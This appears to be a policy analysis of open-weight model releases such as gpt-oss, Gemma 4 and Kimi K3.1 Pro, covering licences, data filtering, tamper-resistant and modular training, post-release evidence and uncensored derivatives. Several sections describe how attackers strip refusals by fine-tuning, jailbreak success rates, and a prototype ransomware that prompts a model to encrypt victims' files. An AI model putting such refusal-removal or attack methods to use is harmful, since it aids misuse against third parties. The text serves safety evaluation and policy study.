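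The third arrangement covers Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta published on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the licence as a "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use the model for free. Meta keeps a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

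Meta now justifies open releases much as OpenAI does. It says it evaluated Muse Spark Open under its own safety framework and that the model met the thresholds for release. It published detailed results in a model card but promised the full evaluation report for later, when people would already have the weights.

The licence terms seem to depend more on a model's commercial value than on its danger. Muse Glimmer, which competes with many free models of its size, has the most permissive terms, while Meta restricts commercial use of a much larger model in the same family. The Muse Model License may also forbid harmful uses, but Meta mentioned only the commercial terms when it announced the model.

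### Why Google moved to Apache 2.0

Google announced the new licence on 2 April 2026, the day it released Gemma 4, and gave three reasons. It said developers would have the autonomy to build on the models however they saw fit, control from running them privately on their own machines, and clarity about their rights without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". The second reason has little to do with the licence, since people could already run the older Gemma models on their own machines. Google gave no safety reason for the change and did not explain why it no longer needed the old restrictions.

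Those restrictions still apply to the older models. Google last modified the Gemma Terms of Use on 1 April, the day before Gemma 4's release, and the terms refer Gemma 4 users to a separate licence. Google's licences therefore still forbid many uses of the weakest Gemma model but none of Gemma 4 31B. This would be strange if Google considered the restrictions an important safeguard.

The shift to Apache 2.0 may mean that the labs now rest their safety case on capability alone. This reading fits OpenAI's choice for gpt-oss. No licence would have stopped the well-funded attacker that the company simulated in its tests, and if gpt-oss stays below High even in such an attacker's hands, a ban on removing refusals adds little protection against severe harm.

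Google more likely gave up a weak control to win users. It has published no dangerous-capability results for Gemma 4 that could support the safety case on their own, and it explained the new licence only in terms of what developers want. It also had a clear commercial motive if its old terms were sending companies to Mistral and Alibaba. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers reacted less to Gemma 4's scores than to its usability and new licence, which one of them summed up as "No strings attached".

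The change probably makes little difference to the risk of a biological attack. It matters more for the everyday harms on Google's old list, which the company's capability thresholds mostly leave out. The worst of these are still illegal, but some only breached Google's terms. For example, a company that built a sexual chatbot on Gemma 3 was breaking its agreement with Google and could have lost the right to use the model. Gemma 4's licence doesn't let Google stop a company from building the same chatbot.

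## Training methods meant to keep a released model below a threshold

If small open models keep improving, a developer that tests honestly will eventually find that its next model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. It could then keep the weights private, or try to make the model worse at the dangerous task while leaving it good at everything else. The second option requires changing the weights, because an attacker can ignore a licence, and the change has to last after someone retrains the model.

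A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, or confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model and delete that part before release. The evidence is strongest for leaving material out, though it comes mostly from work on biology and small models.

### Data filtering in gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered the pre-training data of gpt-oss for harmful content, particularly hazardous knowledge about biology. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an older closed model, and roughly halved several biology datasets.

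To test the effect of cutting biology data, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about as well on general benchmarks but was trained without that cut. They first removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training they had used on gpt-oss. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have scored lower on biology than its general ability would predict, but its scores matched the prediction.

OpenAI takes this result to mean that filtering did not produce "easy wins" for safety, and that attackers may not get quick wins either by giving gpt-oss more biology text, since halving the amount seems to have made little difference.

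The second reading is reassuring only because the safeguard seems to have had so little effect. It also applies better to ordinary biology than to the hazardous material that the CBRN filters removed, which an attacker would be more interested in restoring. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data went through the same filters. If it did, the comparison tests only the effect of the halving.

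Halving a dataset is a weak measure, because a model trained on ten papers about a technique instead of twenty will probably still learn it.

### What happens when nearly everything is removed

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, went much further. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained models from scratch on data from which it had tried to remove everything relevant to biological threats. Its filter had two stages:

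1. A program searched every document for terms drawn from about 24,000 texts on the subject. It let through any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pre-training data.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first had flagged. This removed a lot of harmless biology text, but the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

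The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used harmless questions as a proxy to test their knowledge of biological threats. On one version of the test, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance.

The team then tried to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about those subjects, over 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

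This is much better than earlier results, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the hourly prices thezvi assumed for gpt-oss, whereas OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, but argue that good data would be harder to get. The dataset they used for the attack, together with its related tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, which would stop many lone attackers but not a biology company with its own laboratory records.

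Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. Although the filtered models lacked these facts, they did well because they could still find the answers in the passages. An attacker could get a similar effect by connecting the model to a search engine, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to be dangerous in biology.

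O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with a search engine could find the information in the supplied passages without the model. This is partly right, but a novice may need help understanding what they find. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, until the team also fine-tuned the models. No defence the team tried withstood supplied passages and fine-tuning together.

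It is also unclear how far these results apply to a model like gpt-oss. The team tested factual knowledge in models that were weak for their size and had no instruction training, whereas OpenAI's biology verdict depended on whether gpt-oss could work out why an experiment had failed. Filtering can remove facts a model would need for this, but probably not the general ability to reason.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

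In October 2026, Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a far larger model, this time to limit cyber skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

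Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

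The released model failed twice as many tasks as the version without the removal, but the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. It also put the released model behind DeepSeek's instead of ahead, so Moonshot could say that, by its own test, it had not made the best open hacking model.

Later testing makes the removal look less effective. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network, but AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. OpenAI had already treated a closed model as High in cyber in February, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably be High under OpenAI's definition even with the material removed.

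The likely reason is that finding and exploiting software flaws takes many of the same skills as programming, such as reading code closely, noticing mistakes, using tools and persisting after failed attempts. Moonshot deliberately kept these skills, and reports that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

Moonshot may also have started filtering too late. Constantin describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. If Moonshot began with K3's weights, leaving cyber material out of the new training would not have removed what K3 had already learned. Filtering from the beginning, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have worked better.

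O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Details of a pathogen fit the first description fairly well. Hacking skill doesn't, because a model can learn much of it from ordinary code. Filtering will therefore probably do more against biological risks than against cyber risks. That is a drawback, because the strongest evidence of dangerous open models is in cyber.

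The missing skill may also be easier to restore in cybersecurity, because public hacking challenges are plentiful and an attacker can check automatically whether a solution works. Neither Baptista nor Constantin mentions a test of whether fine-tuning would bring the released Kimi back to 90.5%, so the 81% applies only to the model as released.

### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can also train a model to resist later harmful fine-tuning. One method, TAR, repeatedly simulates such fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the same attack has less effect. If this worked, an attacker would need far more effort to remove the model's refusals or recover dangerous knowledge.

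In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues presented TAR as the first method to stay robust under the rigorous tests they considered. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (December 2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison partly for this reason.

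Other defences have had similar trouble. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) cites a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. This is predictable, because people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, and a real attacker can try something else.

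To make the testing fairer, Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open models and searched for the most effective settings for each pairing of attack and model, usually with 40 trials. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing it was, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model, including five with added defences, reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack on it.

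TAR did slightly better than the others, lowering the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model without it. But it also cut accuracy on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Few people would publish or download a model with that much damage.

One experiment, which helps explain the earlier optimism, limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. Under these limits, a defence called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, neither Booster nor a version of TAR helped much. Reporting only the first result would be accurate but would mislead a developer who was about to publish weights.

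Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Defences against malicious fine-tuning are well known to erode under continued training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is devoted to explaining why.

Hossain and colleagues tested defences meant to keep a model refusing, but not data filtering, so their results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The results support OpenAI's decision to remove gpt-oss's refusals before measuring what it could do, because no available method would have made those refusals last.

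### Modular training

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that there may be promising ways to make open weights safer, citing research by AE Studio and Anthropic on "modular training strategies" as an example. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* identifies the method as GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) had described it earlier in July.

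GRAM addresses a practical drawback of filtering, which Anthropic calls "a blunt instrument". A developer that wants one model with advanced virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for everyone else has to train both, which is extremely expensive for large models. GRAM is meant to produce both from one training run:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject, such as virology.
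2. When the model trains on virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module together. The module learns from all of this text, but the general weights learn from only some of it (about half in the main experiment).
3. When the model trains on general text, the general weights always learn. The developer sometimes switches on a random module too, so that the model works with or without it.
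4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module, and much of the model's knowledge of virology goes with it.

Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge was left by comparing the model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts virology text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means that it predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Even a model trained on no virology would have a ratio above zero, because much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English.

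In models with 800 million parameters, GRAM removed knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code almost as well as filtering did. It produced five versions of the model with the compute needed to train one. The team also hid the labels on half the training data, which is a more realistic test because nobody can label a web-sized dataset perfectly. GRAM then did better than filtering, with an average ratio on removed subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. Once a module starts to specialise in virology, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

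GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas fine-tuning undid most of the effect of an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. But the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say a better-equipped attacker should be able to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

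For an open release, a developer could host the complete model for vetted users and publish a version without the sensitive modules. The experiments are far from showing that this would work. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion. The team measured only how well the models predict text, not whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. Moonshot's difficulty with hacking would probably recur, since Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate skills that overlap heavily.

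Encouragingly, larger models trained without virology fell further behind ordinary models of the same size in that subject, and fine-tuning restored less of the difference. But Roland and colleagues add in a summary of the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Dangerous capability thresholds are also absolute, so a very large model might reach one even with its virology module deleted.

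## Evidence since release on gpt-oss and Gemma

Since attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, the below-threshold findings for gpt-oss and Gemma depend on what people can do with the weights afterwards. gpt-oss has been available for sixteen months and the first Gemma 4 models for eight. Nobody seems to have published a finding that either has reached a dangerous capability threshold, and neither developer seems to have published a reassessment.

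In US government tests, gpt-oss performed well below a closed model that OpenAI also did not treat as High in cyber, which is mildly reassuring about its hacking ability. There is almost no new evidence about biology, where OpenAI's finding was least certain. Hardly anyone outside Google has published results from testing Gemma 4 for dangerous capabilities.

### What each kind of evidence could prove

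| Evidence | What it could prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent capability tests on the released weights | That the model is dangerous as downloaded | A low score may come from refusals or poor tools |
| Tests with better tools or further training | That an attacker could bring the model to a threshold | A failure may only mean that these testers did not find the right method |
| Reports of real misuse | That people use the model to cause harm, and how | They rarely reveal whether the person needed the model |
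| Human uplift studies | How much the model helps people compared with their other options | They are slow and expensive, and usually rely on harmless substitute tasks |

Nobody seems to have published an uplift study, the most direct of these tests, on gpt-oss or Gemma. Almost everything published so far tests the released weights without further training.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open model. By that standard, OpenAI's own study is still the only worst-case assessment of gpt-oss, and Gemma has none.

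### US government tests of gpt-oss

The best independent results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI was investigating the DeepSeek models and used gpt-oss only as a reference.

CAISI used gpt-oss in the same way when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Two of the benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench, measured hacking skills. In CVE-Bench, a model tries to exploit known flaws in web applications, while Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges.

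| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |

GPT-5 solved about 50% more tasks than gpt-oss on both tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not treat any model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. If GPT-5 was below High, gpt-oss very probably was too. OpenAI had made the same argument using o3 as the comparison, but these scores come from a tester that had no part in the decision to release gpt-oss.

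The US government had an interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But a bias toward American models would make gpt-oss look more capable, so it does not weaken the case that the model was below the High threshold.

The results cast some doubt on OpenAI's claim about marginal risk. In its own cyber tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with any other open model. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss scored higher than R1-0528, the main open model in OpenAI's biology comparisons, by 6 points on CVE-Bench and 14 on Cybench. It also scored higher on Cybench than Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months after gpt-oss.

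So gpt-oss may have been the best open model for hacking when OpenAI released it. The evidence is fairly weak, because Cybench has only about 40 challenges and CAISI's comparison leaves out two rival models that OpenAI used for comparison in biology, Qwen 3 Thinking and the original Kimi K2. But OpenAI could have run the same comparison before release.

CAISI's scores for gpt-oss are also much lower than OpenAI's on two tests that both of them ran:

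| Test | OpenAI's score for gpt-oss-120b | CAISI's score for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 62.4% | 42.6% |
| GPQA (general science) | 80.1% | 71.2% |

CAISI lists the model only as "gpt-oss", so a different size or reasoning setting may explain part of the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the agency's SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, supporting software and limits on how much a model may write.

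A 20-point gap is larger than most of the differences that OpenAI's verdict depended on. An independent score is therefore better read as a minimum, and the ranking of models tested the same way is more informative than any single number. CAISI's hacking scores may be too low for both gpt-oss and GPT-5.

CAISI did not report any further training of gpt-oss for these tests, though such training had barely changed the cyber scores in OpenAI's study. Better agent software seemed more likely to raise them. That software has had more than a year to improve since then, but nobody seems to have repeated OpenAI's cyber tests with it.

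### Biology is still almost untested

CAISI's published comparison of gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking included no biology test. The closest was GPQA, a general science test, on which Kimi K2 Thinking scored 83.8%, about 13 points higher than gpt-oss.

CAISI has since built a benchmark of sensitive biological questions and used it on GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open model. The benchmark measures how often a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that gave detailed but wrong instructions would look dangerous on this test, although it would be little use to an attacker. Running the benchmark on gpt-oss would not show whether the model can debug a failed experiment, the skill that mattered most to OpenAI's verdict.

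At the time of release, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect meet the biology threshold, and there is little reason to move far from that estimate. The most relevant later evidence is the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which found no significant uplift on its main outcome. If the models in that trial were at least as good at biology as gpt-oss, a novice would probably not have done much better with gpt-oss. This favours OpenAI, but the evidence comes from tests of other models.

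An outside laboratory could train gpt-oss on its own records of failed experiments and test whether the model then beat the experts on protocol debugging. But a responsible team that succeeded would have good reason to tell OpenAI or a government privately instead of publishing its method. Researchers are therefore more likely to publish a reassuring result than an alarming one, which makes the lack of a public finding weaker evidence in biology than in most fields.

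Gemma has had some outside scrutiny in biology, but only of its refusals. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project, examined how deep the refusals of two small Gemma models go. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret more easily, to examine what happens inside the models as well as their answers.

The two models were Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, and the test set had 75 prompts. E2B is much weaker in science than Gemma 4 31B, the largest model, so even a direct test of E2B's biological ability would be weak evidence about the 31B model.

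The project still shows what open weights make possible. The team ran the Gemma 2 part on a laptop graphics card with 4GB of memory. Nobody outside Google could inspect a Gemini model's internals this way. A well-funded group could use the same access to weights to study Gemma 4 31B properly.

### Jailbreak tests measure something else

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. CAISI found that when it used a common jailbreak on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models it tested, the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American reference models, which included gpt-oss, answered 8%.

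In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, tested attacks spread over longer conversations. According to Cisco, these attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemma-3-1B (25.86%) and most often against Mistral Large-2 (92.78%). The success rates were two to ten times those for single prompts. Cisco attributes much of the difference between models to how the labs trained them, and credits Google and OpenAI with a stronger safety posture than Meta and Alibaba.

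That is probably fair, but Gemma-3-1B is very small and may sometimes have failed to give a harmful answer because it could not follow the conversation. Larger Gemma models might do better or worse. Even in this best result, about a quarter of the attacks worked.

Jailbreak results help a company choose a model for its customer service chatbot, and they indicate how easily someone with no technical skill could misuse the unmodified model. They don't show whether a model is below the High threshold, because anyone willing to alter the weights can skip the jailbreak.

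CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as "a lower bound" because people can remove an open model's refusals, but it did not test a version of the model with the refusals removed. OpenAI tested such a version of gpt-oss before release, so its testing was more demanding than the government's in this respect.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index with the same limitation. The company runs open models locally without separate safety filters, as a motivated attacker would, and scores them on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A weak model and a very dangerous one could both get excellent scores if they refuse reliably.

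### The PromptLock ransomware was a research prototype

The best-known report of malware using gpt-oss came in August 2025, about three weeks after the release. The security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious code.

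ESET learned two days later that the software it had found was a research prototype from New York University's engineering school, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The software had no victims, and Infosecurity Magazine updated its story to explain that the researchers had uploaded it themselves.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that contained plain-English instructions instead of the finished malicious code in ordinary ransomware. Once running on a computer, it prompted a language model to survey the machine, pick out sensitive files, write code to encrypt, copy or destroy them, and compose a ransom note that mentioned what it had found. The team reports that open models could produce working components and complete the process without human involvement.

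This is a real capability, but it falls well short of the automated attacks in OpenAI's definition of High. Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had access to the victim's computer. They did not model gaining higher privileges, evading security software, spreading to other machines or negotiating the ransom.

The rest was mostly ordinary programming. A criminal who could break into a company's network had little need for gpt-oss to encrypt the files, because a program that lists and encrypts files is not hard to write and criminals could already rent ready-made ransomware. Raz and colleagues note that one rental operation, LockBit, was responsible for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022.

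One of their arguments does bear on the threshold. They suggest that replacing human operators with a model could make it profitable to attack victims who were previously not worth the effort. This would count towards High if labour were the main bottleneck for criminals, but breaking into networks is probably a larger one, and gpt-oss had failed to do that in OpenAI's simulations.

The study is better evidence about why criminals might want open weights. Raz and colleagues tested only open models, partly because cloud providers block requests related to ransomware and may suspend the account. A criminal running gpt-oss has no account for a provider to suspend. The researchers did not need a jailbreak because each task looked legitimate on its own, though the models still refused a few.

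### What Google could withdraw

Google's clearest attempt to respond to a complaint about an open model came in November 2025, when it removed Gemma from AI Studio. eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn had written to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to express "profound concern and outrage". When she asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma had generated false allegations against her and links to fake news articles.

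In a second letter, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that removing Gemma from one website did nothing about the hundreds of applications into which developers had already put the same weights (quoted at length in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). By her account, Google acknowledged that developers could still get the model.

She was right about this. Google controlled some of the places where people could use Gemma, but not the copies they had made:

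| Where people used Gemma | What Google could do |
|---|---|
| AI Studio | Remove the model, which it did |
| Google's official download pages | Take them down, though it left the weights available |
| Copies on other people's computers | Nothing in practice |
| Applications that other companies had built on Gemma | Ask the companies to stop, or cite its licence if they had broken the terms |

The removal mainly affected people who relied on Google to host the model. VentureBeat points out that people without a local copy of software can lose access if its owner removes it, and says Google did not clarify whether existing Gemma projects in AI Studio would be affected. Anyone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, including for defamation.

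The withdrawal did not stop Gemma from spreading either. Blackburn's office wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, though this was probably the number of downloads, which is what Google counts. Google's count passed one billion the following August.

Blackburn also noted that Gemini, Google's flagship, did not invent allegations when she asked it the same question. She took this as proof that the problem was Google's choice. One question is weak evidence, since large models also make things up, but Google has more ways to prevent fabrication in a hosted product.

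Defamation is not one of Google's Critical Capability Levels, so the episode isn't evidence that Gemma crossed one. But Google would have had the same options if somebody had discovered that Gemma could help a novice make a pathogen. Blackburn told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them, which nobody could have done for Gemma.

### How quickly altered versions spread

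Less than two weeks after the release of gpt-oss, VentureBeat reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student and Meta researcher, had published gpt-oss-20b-base, a modified version of the smaller model. It drops the step-by-step reasoning and returns the model to roughly the state it was in before OpenAI trained it as an assistant, which also makes it less restricted. Morris released it for research and commercial use.

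The most detailed count of altered models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the security firm found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of these, which run more easily on home computers.

Among the altered models 10a Labs found with an identifiable Western origin, 52% came from Llama, 17% from Gemma and 15% from Mistral. Western models made up 57% of all the altered models, so Gemma accounts for roughly a tenth of the total, or around 1,000 entries. All of these entries are based on Gemma 3 or earlier, because the count ended a month before Gemma 4 came out.

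In the same figures, gpt-oss and the remaining American and European models together make up at most 16% of the Western group. gpt-oss was available for only the last seven months of the period, so a low share would not mean that people find it hard to alter.

10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 new originals a month before an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that this was once a job for a senior employee at a leading lab and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it.

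It is harder to find out how many people use these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of their role in cybercrime, identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face by March 2025, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. That is about 179 million downloads, all before gpt-oss was released. A few very popular models raise the average. Even the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million downloads, and the typical model probably had far fewer than 15,000.

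The two counts are hard to reconcile. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted nearly as many models by March 2025 as 10a Labs found a year later, even though 10a Labs included compressed copies. The teams searched in different ways, and 10a Labs used a language model to classify its results without having people check them. The counts are best treated as rough indications of scale.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend altered models. It classified a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Most have a small following. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, or around seven each. One family of altered models, several of them based on Mistral's, powers 30% of the applications.

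Taking these models down achieves little once others have copied them. The account that published 936 of the compressed copies is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that further copies persist elsewhere. Hosting sites would probably achieve more by focusing on the few accounts that repackage models in bulk, since three of them produced 52% of the copies.

None of this contradicts OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected people to remove the model's refusals, noting that many earlier open models had "uncensored" versions, and they measured its abilities with the refusals removed.

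The implications are worse for Gemma, because Google's published content-safety results for Gemma 4 are for a version that still refuses harmful requests. If people alter Gemma 4 as often as they altered its predecessors, many will use a model whose behaviour Google has not described.

### Neither developer has published a new assessment

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss still carries its original date, 5 August 2025. There is no sign that OpenAI has repeated the malicious fine-tuning with newer methods, although its own framework treats a one-off test as only a lower bound. Google has not published a dangerous-capability assessment of Gemma 4 that it could update.

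Google's Gemma team says in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". Google can count downloads and look at the modified versions people share publicly, but it does not seem to have published any findings from this monitoring about misuse.

Neither company has made a new assessment a priority, perhaps because the released weights can't be recalled. But if OpenAI found that better training brought gpt-oss to High in biology, it could warn governments and the companies that sell synthetic DNA, and leave a larger margin below that threshold in its next open release. It would also learn how much its original test had missed, which nobody can currently estimate.

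Outside testers have also turned to newer models. CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 compare it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and other recent models, but no longer include gpt-oss. That is sensible for an agency tracking the most capable models, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking what the old weights, which stay in circulation, can do as methods for getting more out of them improve.

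### Why a lack of incidents is weak evidence

There seems to be no public case of someone using gpt-oss or Gemma to cause harm on the scale the thresholds describe, but inferring much from this would be a mistake.

Most misuse of an open model would go undetected. NPR reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the US. The story does not name the model, and if the person ran it on their own computer, no developer could have checked the claim. Even after a real attack, investigators would have to find the right computer and recover what its owner had typed.

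Misuse of hosted models is much easier to document than misuse of open ones. The Infosecurity Magazine article that covered PromptLock also describes criminals who used Anthropic's Claude to run an extortion campaign and develop ransomware. They may have chosen Claude because it was better than anything they could download. But Anthropic could also detect the activity on its own service, whereas OpenAI would not have seen the same crimes committed with gpt-oss. A list of known incidents will therefore make hosted models look more dangerous than open ones, even if people misuse both equally.

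Severe attacks are also so rare that a short quiet period is expected either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1% if gpt-oss is below High and 2% if it is really above. The chance of sixteen months without an attack would be 98.7% if the model is below High and 97.3% if it is above. Someone who started with Greenblatt's estimate of 25% that gpt-oss meets the threshold would update it like this:

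(0.25 × 0.973) ÷ (0.25 × 0.973 + 0.75 × 0.987) ≈ 0.247

So sixteen quiet months would lower the estimate from 25% to 24.7%.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. An attacker with a server that can run GLM-5.2 would have little reason to choose gpt-oss instead, so the fact that such an attacker didn't use gpt-oss wouldn't show that it was too weak for the attack.

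This applies less to people with ordinary computers. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking did better than gpt-oss on most of CAISI's tests but had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in the same period. Small models that run on a laptop will probably stay in use long after larger ones overtake them, and a novice working alone is most likely to have one of these small models.

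The absence of a mass-casualty attack since release is some evidence against a very large increase in risk. If gpt-oss had made such an attack so easy that the yearly chance rose to 50%, the probability of sixteen months without one would be only about 40%, and the same calculation would cut the initial 25% to about 12%. But the record so far is almost no help in distinguishing a model just below High from one just above it.

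## Anthropic's decision to publish no weights

OpenAI and Google can't recall gpt-oss or Gemma, or see what most people do with them. Anthropic has avoided this problem by never publishing the weights of a Claude model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic says its early models were below its thresholds, but it has not explained why it keeps their weights private.

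### What Anthropic keeps and what it publishes

*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, July 2026) states that the company "has so far refused to release any open weight models". There is no sign that it has released one since. The refusal extends to models that Anthropic no longer sells. The AI Tools History Archive lists Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3 as retired on 21 July 2025, and *Anthropic models* also marks the small Claude Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5 as retired.

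Anthropic publishes research and some software, including Bloom, an open-source tool for evaluating models, but it does not seem to have published a small language model of its own for researchers to study.

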